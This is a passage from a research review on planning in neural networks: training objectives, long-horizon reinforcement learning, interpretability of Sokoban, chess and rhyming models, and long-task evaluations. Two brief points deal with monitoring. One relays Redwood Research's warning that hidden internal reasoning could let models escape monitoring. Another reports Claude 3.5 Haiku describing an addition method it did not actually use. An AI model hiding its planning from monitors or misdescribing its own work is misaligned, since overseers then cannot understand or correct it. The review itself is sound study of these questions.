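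Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different design. They used up to 200,000 graphs and trained until the networks reproduced the training paths perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is one time in five when the graph has five arms. They would score much higher if each point were graded separately with the correct path supplied. With five arms, a network that guesses the first point and always gets the last three right would score 80%.

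To check the explanation, the researchers gave the networks a random first step along one of the arms. The networks nearly always followed that arm to its tip, whether or not the target was there.

When the networks had to write the path in reverse, from the target back to the start, even those trained from scratch solved the puzzle. They were therefore capable of the backward method but hadn't discovered it from forward examples. A second change, "teacherless" training, replaced the correct earlier points with dummy symbols, so the network had to work out the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually too hard for the networks to learn, but on some easier graphs they learned it and also solved new examples. In one such case, they mastered the later points first, which would be expected if they were working backward from the target.

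Other objectives remove the fixed left-to-right order. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict any part of a text from any other part. In a simple test with key-value pairs, an ordinary next-token model always recalled the value from the key but never the key from the value, while their model did both. They also saw signs of better planning on a small graph puzzle, which makes sense if the puzzle is easier to solve backward.

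The star puzzle result is narrow, though. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with novels, where a model that has read the backstory can easily predict the ending, so it never learns to invent a backstory with an ending in mind. They haven't tested this. They also accept earlier findings that tasks of this kind become learnable when the training text includes the intermediate steps. In the star puzzle, those steps are the reversed path, which the training answers leave out. A model that writes out its reasoning could trace the path backward before answering.

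### Blocking corrections from later tokens

Wu and colleagues also examined how much a language model gains from preparing for later tokens in ordinary text. Their "myopic" training blocks the corrections that normally pass back from later tokens to earlier computations. The network can still read its earlier computations, but it learns to compute only what helps with the current token.

Any shortfall in the myopic network's performance relative to a normal network's measures pre-caching. If there is no shortfall, breadcrumbs (the by-products of predicting the present token) are enough to reach normal performance.

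Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The network reads a stream of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but occasionally it must calculate a sine from each of the previous ten and add them up. Calculating ten sines at once is difficult for a two-layer network, but it can calculate one at each position and store it. In one version, the sum was needed only 1% of the time, so each stored sine had about a 90% chance of never being used. The normally trained network still learned to store them. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always outputs zero.

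On natural text, the difference was small. A GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, where lower is better. A version that couldn't read its earlier computations scored 5.33. The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context, even though its training didn't reward preparing for later tokens. At least for a small model, most of what helps later in ordinary text seems to be breadcrumbs, information the network already computes for its current prediction.

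Larger models relied more on pre-caching. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the disadvantage of myopic training grew with size and was no longer negligible in the largest. Even that model is small by current standards, so frontier models may pre-cache considerably more. But Wu and colleagues trained on passages of only 64 tokens, and their Pythia models started from normally trained weights. The experiment shows preparation over a few dozen tokens but doesn't show whether a model prepares for something thousands of tokens away.

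### Predicting further ahead

Research on multi-token prediction has found a similar effect of model size. This method adds output modules to the network, each trained to predict a token further ahead. Developers hope this training teaches the shared layers to represent more of what is coming, and they can discard the extra modules afterward. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) note in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* that in the original work the method made small models worse at tasks such as coding and began to help only somewhere between one and three billion parameters.

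Zuhri and colleagues trained their own models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 104 billion tokens. At the largest size, multi-token prediction scored below next-token prediction on seven of nine standard language benchmarks. The multi-token model solved 50.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 53.5% for the next-token model. Part of this deficit may arise because the researchers gave the multi-token model three fewer shared layers to keep the models equal in size during training, and didn't add these layers back when they removed its extra modules.

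They think the main problem is that predicting an exact token several places ahead is too hard to be useful for training. In a small network with 16 output modules, the loss rose steadily with a token's distance, and the loss for distant tokens fell more slowly during training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a version of the method for its DeepSeek-V3 model but had it predict only the next three tokens.

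Their alternative is to have the network rank tokens by how soon each will appear, without predicting their exact positions. At 7 billion parameters, this beat ordinary next-token prediction on seven of the nine benchmarks. It also solved star-shaped graphs on which next-token prediction and both kinds of multi-token prediction failed. A rough idea of what is coming may be easier to learn than an exact forecast and still be enough to choose the right first step.

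Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, went further and had the network use its forecasts before choosing a token. They illustrate the idea with a small Sudoku, where each row, column and block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The first empty cell could hold 1 or 3. A later cell can hold only 3, so the first must be 1, but a standard network has to fill in the first cell before it reaches the later one.

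In latent lookahead, the network pauses at chosen places and feeds its internal state back into itself several times before it outputs its next token. Training compares each hidden step with one of the next tokens in the correct answer. The hidden steps can also influence one another in both directions, so what the network computes for the third cell can change its prediction for the first.

Noci and colleagues tested this method on a two-layer network trained from scratch, comparing it with standard training and with "pause" tokens, which give the network extra computation but no practice in looking ahead.

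| Task | Standard training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which point a path reaches | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The gain on full-sized Sudoku is large, and pause tokens produced none of it, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the result. Depth doesn't explain it either, because a standard network with 32 layers reached only 80% on the small puzzles. The improvement on mazes is much less convincing, because the test set contained about 200 mazes. A gain of three percentage points is therefore about six mazes, which could easily be chance.

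Noci and colleagues also added the method to two pretrained language models, with half a billion and one billion parameters. Results on mathematics and logic benchmarks were mixed and overall about the same as with ordinary training. The models seemed to have difficulty learning to look ahead after their original training. The method might work better if used from the start of pretraining, but that would take a lot of computation because each look ahead requires several passes through the network.

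Sudoku also rewards lookahead far more often than most text does, because many cells depend on cells that come later.

### Changing only the number of steps

None of these experiments isolates the effect of length, because harder puzzles usually need more complicated reasoning as well as more steps. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses tasks that differ only in the number of actions needed for success. The decision rules and the structure of the reasoning stay the same.

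Task length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model rarely finds a complete solution to a long task by chance, and that when it does, it is hard to tell which actions contributed. Even a model that performs each step equally well in short and long tasks has far fewer successes to learn from in the long ones.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two methods that restored stable training by reducing the number of decisions. One let the model use larger actions that bundle several steps. In Sudoku, for example, a single action might fill in several cells. The other divided the goal into subgoals, so that feedback could arrive before the end. According to the paper's lay summary, these changes improved performance on Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of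 a traffic jam.

This is strong evidence that length itself can make a task hard to learn, even when the goal is perfectly clear. It doesn't contradict the theorem that longer tasks need few extra attempts, because that theorem assumes the learner repeatedly meets the same few situations. The remedies also show that the number of decisions between useful pieces of feedback matters more than the number of physical operations. However, someone has to choose good bundles and subgoals, which is easy enough in Sudoku but can be the main part of the problem in open-ended work.

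The same pattern appears outside language models. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, a study of learning from recorded experience, used up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many standard methods still levelled off well below the best possible performance, and the study identifies the long horizon as the main cause.

Developers can also start with short tasks and lengthen them gradually. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which the learner gets a reward only if every step is correct. The number of attempts needed to train directly on the full task grows exponentially with the task's length. Starting with short tasks avoids this because the learner becomes reliable at the early steps before the reward depends on later ones. In this model, the gradual approach works as well as rewarding every step.

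*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) takes a more unusual approach that avoids assigning credit to individual actions. It uses evolution strategies, which make small random changes to the network's weights, run complete episodes, and favour the changes that did better. Longer tasks still produce a weaker signal, but the method avoids the extra noise that builds up when training adjusts every action in an episode.

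Kim and colleagues also found that models trained with fewer decisions could often handle longer versions of the task without further training. Other experiments suggest that this ability depends on the kind of training. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter language model learned by imitation to complete every four-step task, but it then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks.

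The compounding formula accounts for most of this. When the model received a correct history, its accuracy on steps after the fourth was 68.8% in the eight-step tasks. At that rate, it would get four steps in a row right about 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%. In the 16-step tasks, its accuracy on the later steps was 50.4%, so it would almost never get 12 in a row right. The drop in per-step accuracy matters as much as the number of steps, since a model that kept its perfect record would have completed every task. The longer tasks also gave the model more intermediate material to track, so length may not be the only cause.

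### Flawed examples and two kinds of feedback

Pretrained models have learned from so much text that it is hard to tell what later training adds. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting with random weights and controlling all of the network's training data.

The tasks involve crafting objects. To make a "Star Elixir", for example, the network needs two intermediate products, and neither is in its inventory. Each of these needs further products, and so on down to the raw materials. The network has to learn the recipes in training and then choose one combination at a time, with irrelevant materials mixed in. Short tasks take up to five steps, medium ones six to eight, and long ones at least nine.

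One version of the network learned to output only the next combination, while another learned to write down the goal, the recipe and the missing ingredients first. The second version completed 98.9% of short tasks, compared with 89.5% for the first, and its lead grew to 46 percentage points on long tasks. This fits the star puzzle result, where the training answers left out the steps that would have made the first move learnable.

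Knowing every step was not enough for longer tasks. A network trained only on short tasks completed 90% of them, 0.4% of middle-length tasks and no long ones. Adding 5% of the middle-length examples raised its success on middle-length tasks to 45%. With all the short and middle-length examples and 5% of the long ones, it solved about 11% of long tasks at least once in eight attempts. But when Men and colleagues added those few long examples, success on middle-length tasks fell from 88% to 42%, then returned to 88% when they added half of all the long examples. Because the results fluctuate this much, the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that a network needs some long examples.

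Men and colleagues then mixed flawed examples into the training data. The network trained only on good examples had an average success rate of 79% across the three task lengths. The rate fell to 26% with equal numbers of good and flawed examples, and to 15% with twice as many flawed examples as good ones. On long tasks, the networks trained on these two mixtures succeeded in 0.9% and 0% of attempts, respectively. Each wrong combination wastes a step, and the network had a limit of 20 steps.

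Like internet text, the flawed examples contained poor choices and left out the planning that the good examples included. They simply announced a selection from the inventory. Some of the damage may therefore come from learning not to plan, as well as from copying bad moves.

The next experiment compared two kinds of further training. GRPO, described earlier, gives the whole attempt a single score. In on-policy distillation, the network attempts the task itself, and a stronger "teacher" model gives probabilities for the possible tokens at each step. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the teacher's. The following table gives average success across all lengths after training on long tasks.

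| Good and flawed patterns in the original data | Before further training | One score at the end (GRPO) | Teacher's advice on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good only | 79.3% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Equal numbers | 26.1% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| Twice as many flawed | 15.2% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

Both methods helped a moderately flawed network, but neither helped one that already planned well. For the worst network, the final score was useless on long tasks because almost every attempt failed, leaving nothing to compare. GRPO did help that network when it trained on short tasks, where it sometimes succeeded, raising average success to 22.6%.

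Token-level teaching also had limits. The worst network still completed only 5% of long tasks afterwards, compared with 58% for the network that had good examples from the start. In the equal mixture, the network trained with GRPO solved 54.7% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, while the taught network solved 46.4%. GRPO seems to have left the network with more varied approaches, while the teacher pushed it towards one. When the teacher had learned different recipes for the same products, its feedback damaged what the student had already learned.

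The method also needs a teacher model that can already plan. It can transfer that ability to another model with little compute, but it doesn't show how the teacher acquired it. To train a first model to plan, a developer needs good, long examples or a reward that the model can sometimes reach.

### Training on long agent tasks

Companies publish few details about how they train their best agents, so more is known about the training of open projects. *KLong* (2026) describes an open-source agent for tasks too long for the usual limits on context and time. Its developers first cut long examples into pieces and trained the model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning with time limits that grew in stages. An automated system, Research-Factory, supplied training data and detailed marking schemes, which can reward partly successful work. KLong substantially outperformed strong comparison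 agents on very long tasks and did well on other coding tasks.

This recipe uses most of the remedies from the controlled experiments. The long examples show the model how steps fit together, and the growing time limits let the model succeed on shorter work first. The marking schemes provide more feedback than a single pass-or-fail result. Developers need all these aids, which suggests that a plain final reward trains agents poorly on very long tasks.

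In his 2025 talk *Longer-Horizon Task Training*, Jason Weston of Meta named three main obstacles: weak credit assignment from final rewards, failures of memory over long contexts, and poor generalisation to new environments and tasks. Zhang describes an "echo trap", in which sparse feedback leads agents to settle into repeating safe behaviour. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), only about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when the reward came at the end, compared with about 95% under a method with denser feedback.

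Many reinforcement learning tasks were also short. *R-Horizon* (2025) points out that training data for reasoning models consisted mainly of separate problems. It links these problems so that later ones depend on earlier answers, and training on the chains improved long reasoning. In *From Player to Master* (2026), a model learned to keep notes to help an agent over a series of games. Training on runs of five rounds gave steadier gains than training on runs of two, and the advantage widened as the series continued. The objective was the same, so the longer runs must have made the difference, probably by giving notes more time to prove useful.

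Training on longer runs can also teach an agent bad habits. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned from runs of different lengths. The agent trained on the longest runs was best at persisting when a task required it to recover from errors. But on some easier tasks, it kept working after it had a good answer, tried to correct a small formatting problem and broke the solution. On one task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts, while an agent trained on shorter runs succeeded in five. Eight attempts are too few to measure the effect well, but the records of the runs make it fairly clear that the agent had learned to persist without learning when to stop.

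Current training objectives encourage planning, but unevenly and only over certain distances. Next-token prediction rewards some preparation for later tokens, and larger networks do more of it. This incentive is weak on ordinary text, and when a shortcut fits most of the answer, next-token prediction can fail to teach the one step that requires planning ahead. Training on examples that spell out the planning helps a great deal. Reinforcement learning rewards planning more directly, if the model sometimes succeeds and the benefit arrives before the episode ends.

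## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

Researchers can't tell from a network's answers alone whether it looked ahead to reach them, so they study its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes an input. They can read information out of the activations, or change them and see what happens.

Researchers record a network's activations over many runs and train a probe, usually a very simple classifier, to predict something from them, such as a move the network will make ten steps later. If the probe predicts the move well, the activations contain information about it, but the network may not use that information, or may not be planning at all. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, although continuing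 the sequence takes no planning.

Changing the activations is a stricter test. Researchers can steer the network by adding a pattern that stands for a different move, or use activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. If the network then acts on the substituted plan, its behaviour must depend on that part of its state. Any large disturbance can change behaviour, so careful researchers also test random changes of similar size.

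The two methods can give very different results. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to predict which way boxes would move and another to predict which way the player would. Both did well, scoring 86 and 72 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. But when the researchers rewrote the activations to indicate a different direction, the network's action changed to match in 49% of cases for boxes and only 7% for the player. The probe could easily read the player's route from the activations, but at most moments that route had little effect on the next move.

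### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network at DeepMind to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. Each level had four boxes, four targets and a new arrangement of walls. After a billion steps of play, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen, compared with 84% for a system that simulates future moves.

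The network built by Guez and colleagues has three layers, which run three times before each move, and it carries its internal state from one move to the next. They judged planning purely by behaviour. The network handled new levels, learned from fairly little data, and solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. A large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so the case for planning depended on what later researchers found in the network's activations.

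Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes given only the board did far worse, so the information came from the network's own computation. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. When a route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. Sometimes it changed which box it would push to which target, a modest kind of subgoal choice.

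To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long path to the same result. The network normally took the short path. They then altered its activations to mark the short path as unused and the start of the long path as planned. Depending on the layer they altered, the network solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases when the detour was for the player, and in 56% to 81% when it was for a box. Random changes to the activations produced the detour in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for boxes.

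*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its internal state is a stack of grids the size of the board, called channels, many of which stand for a direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Learned weights then extend these marks into paths, running straight where possible and turning where necessary. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can take its place. Where two directions are marked on the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

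The weights that extend a path encode where each push would take a box. The network is therefore computing what its later actions would lead to, which is planning in the sense defined earlier. The stored paths also help the network succeed. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had kept from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the 37 other channels.

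It is less clear whether the network compares whole plans. The 2024 study found little evidence that it forms several plans, estimates the value of each and picks the best. The later study suggests that the network instead tends to use the first route to connect, which is usually a short one because all routes grow at a limited speed. The network lost 0.1 points for every step during training, but the values in the path channels don't seem to include that penalty.

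This also explains why extra time helps. Six idle steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the plan decoded by the probes grew longer and more accurate during those steps. In levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it otherwise placed its first box about four steps too early, before its plan was complete.

The network had also learned to delay acting while it planned. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improved faster during them than at comparable moments elsewhere. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network wait six steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, and in these, waiting replaced much of the circling.

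The probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A typical easy level takes about 30 steps, so the plan can cover an entire episode. However, Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because the whole board is visible, the rules never change, and each square has its own place in the network's state. The researchers also adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved corridors up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, no matter how much time it had.

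### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network can spread its planning over several moves, but the chess network studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) has to choose a move in a single forward pass. It is part of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines it with a search through possible moves. Without the search, the network still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

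Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version of it did not. The first three moves of each solution are the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the third move before it makes the first.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time, replacing its activations with those from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential square not directly involved in the test had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

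The researchers also found that one number, among about 1.5 million of its kind in the network, carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero was enough to lower a 50% chance of the right move to 18% or less. A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

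These puzzles were unusually likely to require look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer sequences. The fifth move mattered a great deal in some kinds of position and hardly at all in others. The probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than for an untrained network, and Cruz considers this close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The seven moves are four by the player and three by the opponent. Cruz also found positions where the network considered two lines of play, and disrupting the squares involved in one often made it choose the other.

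A network doesn't always act on a plan it has formed. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted each layer's activations in the chess network into a choice of move. They found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the right answer but the final layer gave a different one. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers overrode the right answer because they favoured safe play, which is sensible in most games. Of these puzzles, 87% required a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

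The chess network's training helps explain why it looks ahead. It learned to predict which moves a search program would rank highest after examining many later positions, so training directly rewarded it for compressing the results of a search into one pass. Training on ordinary text provides a much weaker incentive to do this.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Looking ahead helps a model write rhyming verse, because the last word of a line must both rhyme and make sense. The model could improvise until the final word and then look for a rhyme, or it could pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

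*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes a couplet. It breaks the model's activations down into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

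The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line changed as well. They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote lines for a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The model had built a new line to reach the new ending, so the planned word also affected the words before it.

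In the most closely traced example, the change had an effect only when made at the line break. This suggests that the model chooses the word there and uses that choice in later forward passes.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans. They chose their published examples from the cases they could explain, and they estimate that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can plan a line of verse, but it doesn't show how often models plan in other writing.

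### How many tokens ahead language models plan

Later studies tested open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. The rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes could often identify the rhyme at the break, and did so better in larger models. In the Gemma family, the probe did better at the line break than at the next position, by 11 percentage points at one billion parameters and by 38 at 27 billion.

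Patching gave a very different result. Replacing the activations at the line break with those from another poem switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Those models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, which doesn't require choosing an ending in advance. According to Ma and Rui, an earlier steering study, *What's the plan?*, had found the same in most open models with up to 30 billion parameters.

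Ma and Rui also tested ordinary text, where a probe's accuracy fell with every token of distance. At eight tokens, it was no better than guessing from word frequency. The rhyme information therefore seems to be a response to the requirements of verse.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and also to write earlier text that fits it. The second condition rules out a model that represents an upcoming word but doesn't use it to choose the text before it. In their simplest test, the model completes the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", it must already represent "accountant".

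When choosing between "a" and "an" to fit a later word, the smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", and only those with 14 billion parameters or more succeeded consistently. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing such features made the model worse at choosing "an". Amplifying these features in smaller models corrected many of their mistakes, so those models already had part of the mechanism. In a similar test with numbers, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", because they didn't use the number to choose the verb.

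This kind of planning spans only a word or two. When the same models completed couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line to suit it. Steering them towards a chosen word in prose produced some of this shaping, and more of it in larger models. The ability to reach a planned word grew faster with size than the ability to prepare the text before it.

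The training task seems to matter as well as model size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on artificial grammars with models trained to find paths through networks of points. Before the first output token, the grammar models' activations carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while the path-finding models' activations carried a comparatively large amount about much later tokens. These measurements show only what information was present, but they suggest that models look further ahead when their training task requires it. This also fits the finding that myopic training on ordinary text reduces performance only slightly.

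### Problems solved without visible reasoning

Studies of activations are slow and cover few models. A quicker approach is to make a model answer at once, with no written reasoning, and measure how hard a problem it can solve. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes, and this time horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months for leading models. Claude Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so these numbers are approximate. They are also far below the time horizons of agents that can reason in writing and use tools.

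Greenblatt also found that many recent models do substantially better at mathematics when the prompt contains meaningless filler before the answer, though models from before 2024 showed no such benefit. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute, somewhat as idle steps helped the Sokoban network. Each idle step lengthened the Sokoban network's chain of computation, but filler adds computation only in parallel, so the number of layers still limits how many steps a model can perform in sequence before the first word of its answer.

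In 2026, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extended the measurement to 43 benchmarks in different fields and to newer models, including GPT-5.5. Redwood Research warns that if models can reason at length without writing anything out, developers and monitoring systems could not easily understand the models' motives or catch dangerous planning.

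A problem that takes a person several minutes may require a long chain of internal steps in a network, or a short chain with much parallel work and recall, so human time doesn't measure the number of steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum and working out its last digit in parallel, then combining the two. A person would usually add one column and then the other, carrying the one, and the model described this schoolbook method when asked how it had got the answer. On other questions, the model works in sequence. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates features for Texas and then arrives at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became Sacramento.

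Networks that answer in one quick step can thus contain real plans. The strongest examples cover a few chess moves or a line of verse, and the Sokoban network, which carries its state between moves, can plan a whole level. An agent that works for hours runs many thousands of forward passes, and any plan it has must last from one pass to the next and change as results come in. Stored activations could carry part of such a plan, but much of it is likely to be in the agent's written reasoning, notes and files, which none of these experiments examined. The game or prompt also set the final goal in every experiment. Finding a rhyme eight tokens ahead is therefore weak evidence that a model can manage a week-long project, and even weaker evidence that it can judge which project is worth starting.

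## Tests of trained models as tasks grow longer

Researchers can also test a trained model by giving it longer and longer tasks and recording how often it succeeds. The success rate usually falls, but that alone doesn't show why. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates three explanations. A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail, even if each step is as easy as before. It may also contain harder steps. And the work already done can make later steps harder, for example because an early mistake is still in the files or the record of the run has become long and cluttered.

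Suppose a coding agent has to make four independent repairs to a program, and in separate tests it succeeds at each one 80% of the time. Multiplying the four rates predicts that it will complete all four 41% of the time, so a result of 41% needs no special explanation. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, some of the repairs may be harder than the 80% figure suggests, because the prediction would also drop to about 10% if two of them had success rates of 40%. But if the separate tests confirm 80% for every repair, the likely cause is something about doing them in a single run.

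Peng and colleagues call the unexplained part the horizon residual:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed), where P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here qᵢ is the agent's success rate at stage i when it starts from a checkpoint with all earlier stages correctly finished, and P_observed is its success rate at the whole task in one continuous run. In the example, Γ is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. If Γ is near zero, the separate tests account for the result. A negative Γ means the agent does better in a continuous run than predicted, perhaps because it gets to know the program or fixes its earlier mistakes.

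Measuring the residual well takes many full-length runs. With 100 tests of each repair and 100 complete runs, the 95% interval in this example would run from about 0.8 to 2.0, so the shortfall could be anywhere from twofold to more than sevenfold. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the complete runs, which are also the most expensive. The result also depends on the checkpoints, because a checkpoint can reveal how to divide up the task. Peng and colleagues compared nine earlier studies and found that none carried out the whole procedure, but several isolated one of the three causes.

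### Carrying out a plan that the model already has

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the planning from a long task to test only whether models could carry it out. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and had nothing to decide, and every turn was equally hard.

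Without visible reasoning, nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake by the 15th turn in more than half its runs. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones in the same family, a difference that a single-step test would mostly have missed because the smaller ones also did almost perfectly on the first turn.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so a constant error rate can't fully explain the failures. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were still almost perfect, so greater size largely solved the problem of a long history. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history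 rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

Next-token prediction may explain this. In ordinary text, a page with many arithmetic mistakes is likely to continue with more of them, so a model trained to continue text may continue the mistakes. Qwen3 models that used visible reasoning didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation. Another possibility is that the set-up gave the models a fresh start by removing their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting old turns also helped models without visible reasoning, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

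Visible reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. Without it, even very large models failed on lists of more than about six words. With it, the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

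This is strong evidence that length alone can make a model fail even when it has a perfect plan, and that a history of errors can worsen its performance. But addition is an unusually simple task, because a model can add numbers in any order and a wrong total never blocks a later action or deletes a file. Real agents also get error messages, which the models in this experiment did not.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

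Sinha and colleagues designed their test partly in response to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models solved the puzzle with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero as the researchers added more. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference. The researchers concluded that these models had basic limits in reasoning.

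A reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised two main objections. The first concerned answer length. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. If each move takes about ten tokens, the answer for 15 disks is over 300,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed to produce. Failure on the 15-disk puzzle is therefore not evidence about their reasoning. However, the answer for 10 disks would have fitted, and the models were already failing at that size.

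The other objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be together. The Apple researchers had counted the models' answers as failures even with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, when the puzzle has no solution. The objection is right about these large puzzles but doesn't affect the small ones.

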